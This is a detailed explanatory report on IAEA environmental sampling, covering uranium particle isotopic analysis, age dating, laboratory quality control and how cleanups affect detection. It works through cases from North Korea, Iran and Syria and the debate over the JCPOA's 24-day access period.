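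*Single Particle Uranium Analysis by Triple Quadrupole Time of Flight Mass Spectrometry* (2026) describes both techniques as expensive and slow. Spectroscopy (2025) also lists long turnaround times and limited throughput among the weaknesses of established methods, and describes work at Oak Ridge on a faster plasma-based instrument for measuring single particles. *Accurate automatic analysis of individual uranium particles* (2025) proposes a more modest improvement, in which an LG-SIMS measures particles overnight without an operator. That would shorten the time a sample spends at the instrument, but samples would still have to wait for the instrument to be free.

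### What the isotopes and the shape reveal

The proportion of uranium-235 in a particle gives its enrichment level, which is usually the first thing an inspector wants to know. Two particles with the same enrichment can still have different proportions of uranium-234 if they have different histories. Uranium-234 is lighter than uranium-235, so centrifuges concentrate it even more strongly, and its level also varies slightly with the source ore.

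Uranium-236 forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, and natural uranium contains almost none of it. If a particle has a measurable amount, some of its uranium has probably been through a reactor, been recovered from used fuel at a reprocessing plant and then been fed into an enrichment plant. The country where inspectors found the particle may not have done any of this itself, since it could have bought the uranium or the equipment.

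The amount of an isotope matters as well as its presence. Uranium-232 also comes from irradiation, and it can be measured through the gamma rays from various uranium items. *Gamma-spectrometric determination of 232U in uranium-bearing materials* (Zsigrai, Nguyen and Berlizov, 2015) reports that its ratio to uranium-235, compared with the enrichment level, can distinguish uranium made from reprocessed material from uranium only contaminated by it. A little uranium-236 in a particle has the same two possible explanations. A plant may have processed reprocessed uranium, or fresh uranium may have passed through pipes that once carried it.

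Analysts can learn little from isotopes about what people were doing with the uranium, but electron microscopy helps. In a scanning electron microscope, heavy elements reflect more of the electron beam than light ones, so a uranium particle appears bright against ordinary dust. The beam also makes the particle give off X-rays whose energies identify the elements in it. Fluorine with uranium suggests that the particle is uranyl fluoride and that uranium hexafluoride leaked. A particle with uranium and oxygen but no fluorine could be fuel powder, corroded metal or old uranyl fluoride that has lost its fluorine, so the absence of fluorine does not rule out enrichment.

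A particle's shape can also indicate how it formed. Small round particles can form from a gas leak or molten droplets, while grinding or crushing tends to leave jagged fragments. *How To Find the Needle in a Hay Stack* (Lützenkirchen, 2010) presents isotopic composition as the fingerprint of a plant or process and treats shape, chemical composition and the distribution of elements within the particle as additional evidence. That ranking seems right, since many processes can produce a round particle but few can produce uranium enriched to 60%. Laboratories should photograph a particle before they measure its isotopes, because LG-SIMS destroys much or all of it.

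### Counting the atoms in one particle

A particle's size determines how much a laboratory can learn from it. A sphere of uranium dioxide one micrometer across contains about 5 picograms of uranium, or 1.3 × 10^10 atoms. If the uranium is natural, about 92 million of those atoms are uranium-235 and about 690,000 are uranium-234.

The instrument counts only a small share of a particle's atoms, because most leave the surface without a charge or get lost on the way to the detector. If it counts 1%, it records about 6,900 atoms of uranium-234 and 920,000 of uranium-235. Atoms arrive at random, so a repeat measurement on an identical particle would give a slightly different number, and the typical variation is the square root of the count. The square root of 6,900 is about 83, so the counting error for uranium-234 is about 1.2%. For uranium-235 it is about 0.1%. Errors this small allow laboratories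 to determine the enrichment of a particle far too small to see.

A particle's volume grows with the cube of its diameter, so the atom counts rise quickly with size. The table below assumes natural uranium and an instrument that counts 1% of the atoms. The last column shows thorium-230, the isotope analysts use to work out a particle's age.

| Diameter (micrometers) | Uranium (picograms) | Uranium-235 counts | Uranium-234 counts | Thorium-230 counts after 20 years |
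|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 920 | 7 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 5 | 920,000 | 6,900 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 920 million | 6.9 million | 390 |

A laboratory could still distinguish natural uranium from reactor fuel in a particle a tenth of a micrometer in size, because the counting error for uranium-235 is about 3%. It could learn almost nothing about the particle's uranium-234.

### Why age is harder to measure

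A particle's age would often be the most useful fact about it, because it could show whether nuclear work took place before or after a state says it stopped. Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230. Purifying uranium removes the thorium, which then slowly builds up again. The more thorium-230 a particle contains relative to its uranium-234, the longer ago the uranium was purified.

The buildup is extremely slow. *IRMM-1000a and IRMM-1000b uranium reference materials certified for the production date* gives a half-life of 245,250 years for uranium-234, which means that about 2.8 atoms in every million decay each year. Thorium-230 has a half-life of about 75,700 years, so hardly any of it disappears again within a few decades. For young uranium the full decay equation reduces to a simple one:

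age in years ≈ (thorium-230 atoms ÷ uranium-234 atoms) ÷ 0.0000028

In the one-micrometer particle of natural uranium, the 690,000 atoms of uranium-234 produce only about 39 atoms of thorium-230 in 20 years. Counting 1% of these gives an average of 0.4 counts, so most such particles would give none. The instrument that Groopman, Williamson and colleagues (2025) used in *Uranium particle age dating, aggregation, and model age best estimators* can count about 3.9% of the atoms, which raises the average only to about 1.5 counts. The detector also registers false counts. They kept these to an exceptionally low rate of about 0.0015 a second, but a typical measurement counts thorium for 400 seconds in total, which adds 0.6 false counts on average. That is more than the 0.4 real counts expected when 1% of the atoms are counted.

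A particle 10 micrometers across has a thousand times as many atoms as one 1 micrometer across and would give about 390 thorium counts. The counting error is then about 5%, or one year for a 20-year-old particle. Calibration adds about another 3.5%, because thorium and uranium differ in how easily their atoms become charged, and laboratories have to measure that difference on particles of known age.

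High enrichment helps almost as much as size because it raises the share of uranium-234, which can be about 1% in weapons-grade uranium, compared with 0.0054% in natural uranium. A one-micrometer weapons-grade particle would produce about 73 thorium counts after 20 years and could be dated to within two or three years. If there were no false counts, a particle expected to produce more than about three counts would produce none less than 5% of the time. Zero counts would therefore indicate that the weapons-grade particle's uranium was purified within about the past ten months, whereas for a natural uranium particle of the same size the limit would be about 150 years.

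Szakal, Simons and colleagues showed in *Advances in Age-Dating of Individual Uranium Particles* (2019) that dating works on single particles between 0.6 and 6.8 micrometers across and between 15 and 60 years old. They also proposed pooling the counts from several particles with identical isotopes, as if they were one larger particle. At an inspected site, however, particles with the same isotopes may come from different years, and their combined age would then be an average that matched none of them. Pooling also adds up the false counts. A hundred of the one-micrometer natural particles would give about 39 real thorium counts at the 1% rate, along with about 60 false ones.

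Groopman and colleagues tested the method on uranium of known age, enriched to about 63% and purified on 1 September 2021. Over the next three and a half years, they measured 91 particles of it. The measured ages increased at the same rate as the true ages, but all were about 0.21 years too old. The purification had removed 99.3% of the thorium that had built up in the uranium since 1989, and the remaining 0.7% was enough to shift the apparent purification date to June 2021. A less thorough purification would cause a larger error. If a plant left 10% of the thorium in ten-year-old uranium, the product would already look a year old on the day it was made.

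Laboratories that analyze bulk samples can check for leftover thorium by dating the uranium a second way, using the decay of uranium-235 to protactinium-231. If the two ages agree, the purification was probably thorough. *Dual Chronometer Measurements of Uranium Particles by LG-SIMS* (Williamson, Groopman and Simons, 2023) describes work on getting both ages from a single particle.

The date of purification becomes harder to pin down as the uranium ages. More thorium builds up, but the random variation in the count grows too. For the weapons-grade particle, the error is about 1.2 years when the uranium is five years old and about 2.3 years when it is 20. An early inspection might therefore distinguish two production runs a couple of years apart when a late one could not.

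The date also refers to the uranium's last chemical purification, not to when the dust landed on the floor. Uranium purified in 1995 that escaped from a drum in 2015 would still date to 1995. This distinction matters for the reported dating of particles from Turquzabad. In its 2025 report, the IAEA said that its own laboratory and others in the network were still developing their ability to date uranium particles. An age from a large, highly enriched particle can be strong evidence, but one from a few small natural particles deserves little weight unless it comes with a full margin of error.

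### North Korea's plutonium in 1992

Plutonium is much easier to date, and its age helped to expose a false declaration by North Korea. In May 1992 the country reported that it had separated plutonium at its Yongbyon nuclear complex only once, in the spring of 1990, and that this had produced about 100 grams from a small reactor's damaged fuel rods. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), inspectors sampled the plutonium itself, the waste from separating it and material caught in the equipment. They also swiped the insides of glove boxes, the sealed cabinets with built-in gloves in which workers had handled the freshly purified plutonium.

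The dating relied on americium-241, which forms when plutonium-241 decays. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of only about 14 years, so it decays some 17,000 times as fast as uranium-234. For every 100 atoms of plutonium-241 still present, there are about 5 atoms of americium-241 after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. Laboratories can easily measure such differences. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, all the glove-box samples should have given that date, but they indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

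Poor purification in 1990 could have left americium in the plutonium and made it look as if it came from 1989. It could not have made the plutonium look younger, so the 1991 date is harder to explain as an error. Mixed dust from two operations would give a date between them, which cannot account for a date later than the only declared operation. Workers might have purified the 1990 plutonium again in 1991, but that would have been another operation missing from the declaration.

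The proportions of the plutonium isotopes provided separate evidence. Chemical separation does not change these proportions, so plutonium left in the waste should match the plutonium recovered from the same fuel. The IAEA found that the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the plutonium that North Korea had presented, so at least some of the residue must have come from other fuel.

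The share of plutonium-240 also indicates how long fuel spent in a reactor. Plutonium-239 forms first, and some of it absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, so the share rises with irradiation. The IAEA calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed. More irradiation generally means more plutonium in each rod, so the declared plutonium total was probably too low as well.

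North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment with research reactor fuel had mixed with the newer waste. Such mixing could change the isotopes in a waste tank. The explanation is much less convincing for glove boxes at the end of the process, where workers handled purified plutonium and which the old waste should not have reached. Albright reports that some US and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account could explain a few of the discrepancies, but that those involving the glove boxes remained. North Korea also produced few operating records to support its account.

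The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. The discrepancies might have come from extra research-reactor fuel, which would have yielded at most a few tens of grams, or from undeclared rods from the larger reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) concluded that additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms," could not be ruled out. Albright, who also drew on information from intelligence agencies, thought North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons.

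To narrow the range, the IAEA asked to sample two suspected waste sites. Its officials had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen what looked like a one-story building. They later learned that it had another level underground. North Korea refused further access, saying both were military sites, and in April 1993 the IAEA's Board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement. A year later North Korea unloaded the reactor before inspectors could select rods from known positions in the core. Those rods might have shown whether North Korea had replaced any of the original fuel.

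In North Korea, the inspectors had a declared plant, fresh residue, a sample of the product and a detailed account to test. At a suspected secret workshop, analysts may have only a few uranium particles.

### False positives and quality control

Contamination can lead a laboratory to find something that was never on the surface an inspector wiped. The main protection is the blank, a clean cloth or disc that goes through the same procedure as the real samples. Any uranium on it must have come from the cloth or disc, the chemicals, the air or the instrument. In bulk analysis, laboratories subtract this amount from their results. If a blank contains a particle of enriched uranium, they have to consider whether similar particles in the real samples came from the same source.

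Laboratories also need blank measurements for their instruments, because detectors register false counts. Groopman and colleagues keep a running record of these counts, collected overnight and on clean discs, and use the latest 16,000 seconds of it to correct the ages they calculate for particles. The manufacturer's specification for the detector allows almost three false counts a minute, which would add up to about 20 during a typical thorium measurement. Without a correction, a laboratory using a detector with that many false counts could conclude that a particle purified a week earlier was much older.

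Hydrogen can make uranium look like plutonium. On discs covered with carbon tape, more than one uranium ion in a thousand may carry a hydrogen atom. A particle of pure uranium would then seem to contain about one atom of plutonium-239 for every thousand of uranium. Analysts can guard against this mistake by measuring particles they know contain no plutonium.

When particles clump together, an instrument can report an isotope mix that no particle in the sample has. If a particle enriched to 60% sticks to a natural one of the same size, the pair looks like a single particle enriched to about 30%. An analyst might wrongly conclude that a plant had made 30% enriched uranium. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Determining Undeclared Nuclear Activities Using Isotopic Abundances of Uranium Particles* (2025) describes a test with four uranium powders of known composition. In an ordinary LG-SIMS scan,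 the four groups blurred together. All four became distinct when the researchers first separated the particles with a micromanipulator, a tool for moving objects under a microscope. A laboratory should therefore be cautious about an intermediate enrichment level that appears only in an automatic scan.

Chance also produces errors. If a laboratory measures a thousand identical particles and flags every result outside its 95% range, it will flag about 50 by chance. Measuring more particles improves the odds of finding a rare one but also produces more false positives, so analysts need a stricter threshold or a second measurement. They often can't measure the same particle again because the first measurement has used most of it up. They can look for a similar particle on the same cloth or on a duplicate that a different laboratory has analyzed. Agreement between two laboratories makes an instrument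 error unlikely, although both may have made the same calibration mistake.

The IAEA checks its partners through regular comparison exercises covering the main techniques. Laboratories also use manufactured reference particles with a known composition, but the stated composition can be wrong. One team calibrated its instrument with particles it had made from uranium and thorium and got a calibration factor of 0.53, whereas other laboratories had found about 0.79. Groopman and colleagues traced the difference to the thorium compound, which had absorbed water before the team weighed it, so the particles held about 30% less thorium than intended. Using the wrong factor to date uranium would have made a 20-year-old particle appear about 30 years old. Such an error could reverse the conclusion in a dispute over whether a state stopped its work in 2003.

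None of these checks can detect a particle that fell from an inspector's sleeve onto the cloth during the visit. Analysts depend on the swipe of the inspectors' clothing to detect such particles.

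## What cleaning and delay remove

A laboratory can measure only the particles that are still there when inspectors arrive. At several sites in Iran and one in Syria, the host had months to clean, refit or demolish before anyone took a sample. How much evidence it destroyed depended mainly on whether workers cleaned the contaminated surfaces or removed them.

### Why particles survive cleaning

The molecular forces holding a one-micrometer uranium particle to a floor are many thousands of times its weight. Smaller particles stick better relative to their weight, because weight decreases with the cube of the diameter and the sticking force only in proportion to the diameter. Running water dislodges fewer particles than one might expect because it hardly moves within a few micrometers of a surface, where the particles are.

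Washing still removes a lot of dust, and it can destroy some particles. Uranyl fluoride, which forms when enrichment gas leaks, dissolves readily in water, while uranium oxide hardly dissolves. The dissolved uranium may dry elsewhere as a thin film that bulk analysis could detect, but inspectors can no longer measure the enrichment level of each original particle.

Paint covers particles without removing them. A swipe of the new paint would miss them, but an inspector could take a paint chip or wipe places that painters skip. Refitting a room can even spread the evidence, because drilling into walls and pulling out panels stirs up old dust, some of which settles on the new surfaces.

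Contamination can stay on equipment for decades. By November 2003, inspectors had found plutonium in a used glove box at Isfahan that did not match the plutonium Iran had shown them. According to the IAEA (2004), Iran attributed the plutonium in the box to work on smoke detectors between 1982 and 1984, and said that the box had been moved to another building in 1990 and to a warehouse in 2000. If that account is correct, the residue had survived two moves and about 20 years.

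A host can remove far more by taking the contaminated material away. Most dust that falls on open ground stays in the top few centimeters of soil, which a bulldozer can scrape off in a day. Demolition mixes a building's dusty inner surfaces with tons of uncontaminated concrete, which itself contains natural uranium. Removing the equipment takes away the most contaminated surfaces.

However, such work is easy to see in satellite images, and it often just moves the evidence. In the summer of 2003, the IAEA found depleted uranium in a sample of uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate product of conversion, at a laboratory in Tehran. Iran, which had declared no such material, then admitted to experiments in another laboratory around 1990. It said that this laboratory no longer existed, but some of the material made there had survived elsewhere.

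Delay alone removes little uranium indoors, but it can remove nearly all of a material that decays quickly. Between 1989 and 1993 Iran irradiated bismuth in a research reactor to make polonium-210, which has a few civilian uses and can help start the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. Polonium-210 has a half-life of 138 days, so after ten years only about one atom in 100 million is left. The IAEA learned of the work in 2003 from the reactor's operating records. When it asked to see the glove box the scientists had used, Iran said it had thrown the box away.

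### A simple model of detection

The chance of finding something after a cleanup depends on four quantities:

expected particles found = deposited × share surviving × share of survivors collected × share the laboratory finds

Suppose, using invented figures, that some activity left 1,000,000 particles in a building and 0.01% of them, or 100, survived the cleanup. If the inspectors' swipes pick up 1% of these, or one particle on average, and the laboratory finds half of the particles on the cloths, the expected number of finds is 0.5. If each particle's fate is independent of the others', the chance of at least one find is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%.

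Inspectors cannot change how much the host removed, but they can collect a larger share of what remains. If they collect 10% of the remaining particles, the expected number found rises to 5 and the chance of finding at least one rises to 99%. A more thorough cleanup can cancel that gain, as the table shows. In all four rows, there are initially 1,000,000 particles, and the laboratory is assumed to find half of those it receives.

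| Share surviving | Share collected | Expected finds | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 5 | 99% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.001% | 10% | 0.5 | 39% |

A single particle may not be enough, since the host can blame it on contamination. If the IAEA wanted at least three particles before confronting a state, its chances of finding them would be about 1% in the first row and 88% in the second.

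The model is too optimistic if the surviving particles lie close together. Suppose all 100 surviving particles in the second row are in one drain, the team has a 10% chance of choosing that drain, and its swipes would then pick them all up. The expected number of finds is still 5, but the chance of finding anything falls from 99% to 10%. This is one reason to wipe many kinds of surface, not just many patches of floor.

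The laboratory's share is the best known of the four inputs, because analysts can test themselves on cloths with a known number of particles. The share collected is harder to estimate. A team that wipes 20 patches of 0.1 square meters each in a building with 2,000 square meters of surface covers 0.1% of it, but may collect a much larger share of the dust if it picks the right places. The number deposited depends on how much material people handled and how carelessly, which is often what inspectors are trying to find out.

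The share of particles that survives a cleanup is the model's least certain input. Nobody counts the particles at a secret site before and after a cleanup, and the share depends on the building materials, the workers' effort and how well they know where the dust is. Estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100. The model is therefore useful for comparing one inspection with another but cannot give a reliable probability for a real site.

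### Kalaye Electric, 2003

In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it had made centrifuge parts at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, but said that it had never tested them with nuclear material, there or anywhere else. Inspectors first visited the workshop in March. In June the IAEA's head called on Iran to allow sampling there, and in July Iran refused. Inspectors finally took swipe samples during a visit from 9 to 12 August.

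By then the building had changed. The IAEA's August 2003 report to its Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, noted "considerable modification of the premises" since March. Iran said it was turning the workshop from a storage facility into a laboratory for measuring nuclear material. The IAEA warned that the changes might make the sampling less accurate.

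The swipes nevertheless contained particles of low-enriched and high-enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared stock, according to the IAEA's November 2003 report of the same title. The agency presented the results to Iran on 16 September. On 21 October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with small amounts of uranium hexafluoride in 1999 and 2002. Iranian officials then said the tests had used the 1.9 kilograms of gas missing from two cylinders, a loss they had earlier blamed on leaking valves.

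The swipes probably helped bring about this admission, but Iran was also under pressure from other evidence. Inspectors had noticed the missing gas in March, and in June the IAEA's centrifuge experts had concluded that Iran could not have developed the machines at its Natanz plant without testing them with uranium hexafluoride. The particles did not directly prove that the tests had taken place, because Iran attributed the particles to contaminated parts it had bought abroad.

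Enriched particles at Kalaye survived up to five months of building work. How many did not survive is unknown, because inspectors had no swipes from March to compare with those from August. Some survival is unsurprising given the amounts involved. If one millionth of the 1.9 kilograms of gas had leaked, it would have contained enough uranium for about 250 million particles of 5 picograms each. At the invented rates in the table's first row, inspectors would expect to find about 125.

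Iran had also moved equipment and pipes from the tests to Natanz. According to the IAEA's September 2004 report, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, inspectors went there in July 2004 to recover the uranium still inside them.

### Lavisan-Shian, 2004

Iran removed the buildings themselves at Lavisan-Shian, a military research site in Tehran. The Physics Research Center had worked there from 1989. Iran said that the center's job was to prepare for nuclear attacks and accidents and to advise the Ministry of Defense, and that the site had held no nuclear material that Iran had to declare. Iran gave the IAEA a list of eleven activities at the center but refused to list its equipment, citing security.

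The site had drawn suspicion partly because of two whole body counters, instruments that measure radioactivity inside a person. Satellite images taken between August 2003 and May 2004 showed that Iran had razed the site, as reported in Gulf News' *No sign of nuke work at suspect Iran site*. The IAEA dated the demolition to after November 2003. It asked for access on 22 June 2004, and its inspectors were there six days later.

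In September 2004, the IAEA wrote that it had taken samples from the site and was analyzing them. In November it reported that soil and vegetation samples had shown no evidence of nuclear material, but added that detection "would be very difficult in light of the razing of the site." These reports contradict Albright and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that the cleanup had been so thorough that no environmental sampling was possible. Albright and colleagues also say that Iran refused access to the rubble it had hauled away, which the IAEA does not mention in either report's account of the site.

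Inspectors also sampled the two whole body counters and a trailer that had reportedly housed one of them at Lavisan-Shian. The IAEA thought Iran's account of the counters plausible, but by November Iran had not presented the trailer that had held the other counter.

The IAEA got a different result when it later took swipes from vacuum equipment once stored at Lavisan-Shian. Lewis (2012), in *Say “Landscape Architect” in Farsi*, recalls that it found uranium particles enriched to 36% and 54%. Iran said that the equipment had arrived contaminated from its foreign supplier. The particles could have reached the equipment before, during or after its time at Lavisan-Shian, so they do not show that anyone handled enriched uranium there. But they show why inspectors should look for equipment removed from a demolished building, because it may still carry dust when the ground no longer does.

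Enriched particles would not fit what the IAEA now believes happened at the site either. According to Albright and colleagues' summary of the agency's 2025 assessment, Iran drilled and processed natural uranium there at least twice in 2003 to make neutron sources for weapon tests. Iran rejects this and says the agency has provided no supporting documents. If the assessment is right, the 2004 sampling missed nuclear work. Dust from such drilling would also have been hard to distinguish from the natural uranium in ordinary soil.

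Iran has given a consistent reason for the demolition. In 2004 it told the IAEA that the Ministry of Defense had been ordered to return the land to the city of Tehran after a dispute, and it supplied documents. Iran's mission in Vienna added in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that the city had wanted the land for an expressway. Lewis reports that there was a park on the site by 2012, though there could also have been a road on part of the land. In its November 2004 report, the IAEA wrote that it was still assessing information about Lavisan-Shian and waiting for more, so the report did not close the matter, although Iran maintains that it did.

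Years later, the IAEA had new questions about a disc of natural uranium metal that might have been at the site in 2002 or 2003. The agency explained in its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) that it had not asked to return because it saw "no verification value" in another visit after the extensive cleanup and leveling in 2003 and 2004. A second round of samples would probably have been clean whether or not the disc had ever been there.

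The agency looked for the disc itself instead. In September 2020 inspectors checked whether it was among the material under IAEA seal at a declared facility where Iran had made uranium metal between 1995 and 2000, but the result was inconclusive.

### Dair Alzour, 2007 to 2026

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Israel later described the building as a nuclear reactor under construction. Syria denied this and leveled the site. Inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008, and the IAEA reported that their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles had come from the Israeli missiles, an explanation the IAEA considered unlikely.

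Uranium particles survived both the bombing and the clearance of the Syrian site, and they showed that processed uranium had been there. They could not establish what the building had been, and a reactor that had never run would have made no plutonium for inspectors to find. Syria could keep disputing that the building was a reactor for as long as it kept inspectors away.

In 2024 Syria allowed sampling at three other places that the IAEA considered functionally related to Dair Alzour. Arms Control Today (2025) reports that samples from one of them contained many processed natural uranium particles, some consistent with the conversion of ore concentrate to uranium oxide. Some news reports have wrongly placed these samples at the bombed site.

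ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026) gives the IAEA's later view of the three places. One was for converting uranium or making fuel, which fits the particles. The second was a temporary store for construction materials. The third was also a store, but Syria had planned to use it for reprocessing as well, which swipes could not have revealed because Syria had not carried out the plan.

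The investigation moved much faster after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in late 2024 and the new government agreed to cooperate. On 17 July 2026 the government told the IAEA about a hidden store of nuclear material, according to L'Orient Today's *Nuclear material found in Syria will remain in the country, Shaibani says*. Grossi visited with a team of inspectors in August, and later said they had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). They found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) gives the amount in fuel rods as 55 tons. The team also saw a large store of graphite linked to the project, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites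 for first time* (2026).

At Dair Alzour itself, Syrian crews dug into the leveled ground in coordination with the IAEA. On 29 August, inspectors saw cooling infrastructure that the crews had uncovered, which the agency called consistent with that of a nuclear reactor. Clearing the site had hidden these remains but not removed them, and they were still recognizable 19 years after the bombing.

On 1 September 2026 the IAEA told its members that it had resolved its outstanding questions about Syria. The UK government's *UK statement to the September 2026 IAEA Board of Governors* (2026) notes that one matter left for further work is where the uranium came from. The samples from 2008 had given the agency a reason to keep asking, but no one could have inferred 73 tons of metal from a few particles in the desert. The answer came from a new government, an excavation and a hidden store.

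### The argument over 24 days

How long traces last became part of a political dispute in 2015, when Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Under the deal, the IAEA could ask Iran about suspicious activity at an undeclared place and request access if the answers did not satisfy it. The two sides then had 14 days to agree on arrangements. If they failed, a commission of the parties had seven days to decide what Iran should do, which required the votes of five of its eight members. Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days.

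Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary and a physicist who helped negotiate the deal, argued that work with uranium leaves traces that would outlast such a delay. Critics, including Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, replied that Iran could clear out a small installation in that time. They also worried about weapons development that uses no nuclear material and so leaves no nuclear traces.

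The three cases give Moniz's claim considerable support, since in two of them particles survived for much longer than 24 days:

| Site | What happened before sampling | Time available | Uranium found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric | Refitting | Up to 5 months | Enriched particles |
| Lavisan-Shian | Demolition and leveling | Up to about 8 months | None |
| Dair Alzour | Bombing, then clearance | 9 months | Processed natural particles |

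Inspectors also found processed uranium at Turquzabad about three months after they first saw signs of a cleanup there, and at Marivan about a year after they first saw such signs. At Varamin, they found it about 16 years after Iran had demolished most of the buildings.

These cases show that traces can outlast 24 days, but not that they nearly always do. The selection is also biased because it leaves out any secret workshop that a host cleaned so well that inspectors found nothing, unless other evidence emerged.

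A shorter time limit would not have helped at Lavisan-Shian. Iran gave access within six days of the request, but it had demolished the buildings before the IAEA asked. The 24-day period began only with a formal request for access, and the deal set no deadline for the questions and answers that came first. A host that noticed a suspicious satellite photograph in the press, or obtained the agency's plans, could have started cleaning much earlier.

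In practice, the limit did not guarantee access within 24 days. In January 2020, the IAEA used the Additional Protocol to request access to two sites. The deal was still formally in force, although the United States had left it. Iran refused the request, and inspectors did not get in until August and September.

The critics' point about small installations is plausible, though none of these cases really tests it. Kalaye was a small operation, and enriched particles remained even though Iran had far more than 24 days. But Iran was refitting the workshop, whereas a crew that knew which room to clear could rip out its floor, plaster and ventilation and truck everything away within three weeks. If the work had involved only a few grams of uranium, swipes might well miss the few particles left. The crew would also have to avoid spreading dust through the rest of the building, which is difficult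 in a demolition.

The critics were right about work that doesn't involve nuclear material, but delay is only part of the reason. Swipes would find nothing even on the first day, so inspectors would depend on instruments, test chambers and papers, most of which a host can remove in a few days. The problem came up again at Parchin, where Iran had altered the site before inspectors took samples.

Moniz's argument was therefore sound for uranium work of any size in a building that was still standing. It was weaker for a small operation whose rooms the host was willing to strip completely, and it did not apply to non-nuclear work.

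### What a clean result means after a cleanup

Clean samples are evidence of absence only if the inspectors would probably have found something had it been there. Analysts can use the detection model to quantify this. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that people handled uranium in a building, and the samples come back clean. If the chance of detecting such work was 99%, the analyst should now put the probability below 1%. If the chance of detection was 39%, the probability falls only to 38%. If it was 5%, as it might be at a razed site, the probability is still 49%.

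In October 2003 IAEA inspectors visited three places in an industrial complex at Kolahdouz, in western Tehran, that press reports had linked to enrichment. They saw no work directly linked to enrichment, and their samples gave no sign of nuclear material. A year later the IAEA wrote that it had found no nuclear-related activities at Kolahdouz. Its samples from Lavisan-Shian also gave no sign of nuclear material, but it wrote that it could not verify what had taken place there because the buildings were gone.

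The result from Kolahdouz was stronger because inspectors had both seen and sampled the premises. It still applied only to the places they visited and to work with nuclear material. At Lavisan-Shian, the samples ruled out heavy contamination of the soil that remained in June 2004, but not work inside a building whose rubble had been removed.

An innocent site will produce clean samples however often its owner renovates it, so a clean result after a cleanup is not a sign of guilt either. If the samples are uninformative, suspicion should stay about where it was before the visit, and only the cleanup itself could justify increasing it.

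### When cleaning is itself evidence

A cleanup counts against the host if a host with something to hide would be more likely to do it than an innocent one. Companies and armies often refit workshops, so building work alone is weak evidence. At Kalaye the timing was suspicious because the changes came between the inspectors' first visit and their first swipes, when Iran was refusing to allow sampling. Iran's later admissions made an innocent explanation still less likely. The IAEA concluded in November 2004 that Iran's cooperation until October 2003 had been marred by extensive concealment and delays in access, and it cited Kalaye as an example.

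The Lavisan-Shian case is less clear. A city that takes over a military site for a road or a park has an ordinary reason to knock down the buildings, and it may need to level the ground as well. Gulf News reports that the United States accused Iran of digging out and removing a lot of soil, which would go further than leveling. The demolition also came soon after Iran promised, in October 2003, to disclose all its nuclear activities, when inspectors might have wanted to see the site. But it was a defense research site and may have held secrets unrelated to nuclear weapons. The demolition is reasonable grounds for suspicion, but it does not show what Iran wanted to hide, if anything.

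Iran complains that the IAEA portrays even routine civil projects as sanitization. The warning is fair, because an agency that treats all demolition as concealment will sometimes be wrong. But a host with an innocent project can help prove it by inviting inspectors before demolition starts, keeping the equipment where they can swipe it, and letting them sample the debris afterward. If Albright and colleagues are right that Iran denied inspectors access to the rubble from Lavisan-Shian, Iran gave up the best physical evidence that could have supported its account.

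## Tracing a particle to its source

A uranium particle on a cloth shows that material of a certain isotopic composition reached the surface an inspector wiped. To conclude that someone enriched or processed uranium in that room, the IAEA has to rule out the other ways the particle could have got there. In its disputes with the agency over enriched particles, Iran has mostly contested their origin, not the laboratory measurements.

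### How a particle reaches a surface

The most direct source of particles is uranium work at the site, which leaves dust nearby. Particles can also arrive on equipment used elsewhere. A second-hand centrifuge may carry dust from the plant where it first ran. When mechanics take it apart, the dust spreads to their tools, the floor and new parts that have never held uranium.

People carry particles on their shoes, clothes and gloves. A technician or inspector who spends the morning at a declared enrichment plant can leave enriched dust on an office chair in the afternoon.

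At a plant that enriches uranium openly, inspectors may know where a particle came from but not how to interpret it. If the process fluctuates, a little gas can briefly reach a higher enrichment than the operator intended. Someone may also have planted the particles to incriminate the host country, as Iran has suggested about other sites.

These routes can overlap. Iran admitted testing centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye Electric, and it also kept imported centrifuge parts there. Proof that the parts arrived contaminated would not show that all the enriched uranium dust in the workshop came from them.

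### How inspectors tell the routes apart

Inspectors start with how many particles they found and where. A leak usually leaves many particles close to the source and fewer farther away, while shoes leave a few where people walk. Contaminated equipment leaves particles wherever it has stood, so inspectors need to know where each machine has been as well as what is in each room now.

The IAEA also compares the particles with material the state has declared. Iran said it had used lasers to enrich uranium to 0.8% at Lashkar Ab'ad, a site near Tehran. The IAEA measured 0.99%, with a margin of error of 0.24 percentage points, and judged this consistent with the declaration, though the measurement was also consistent with a true level of 1.2%.

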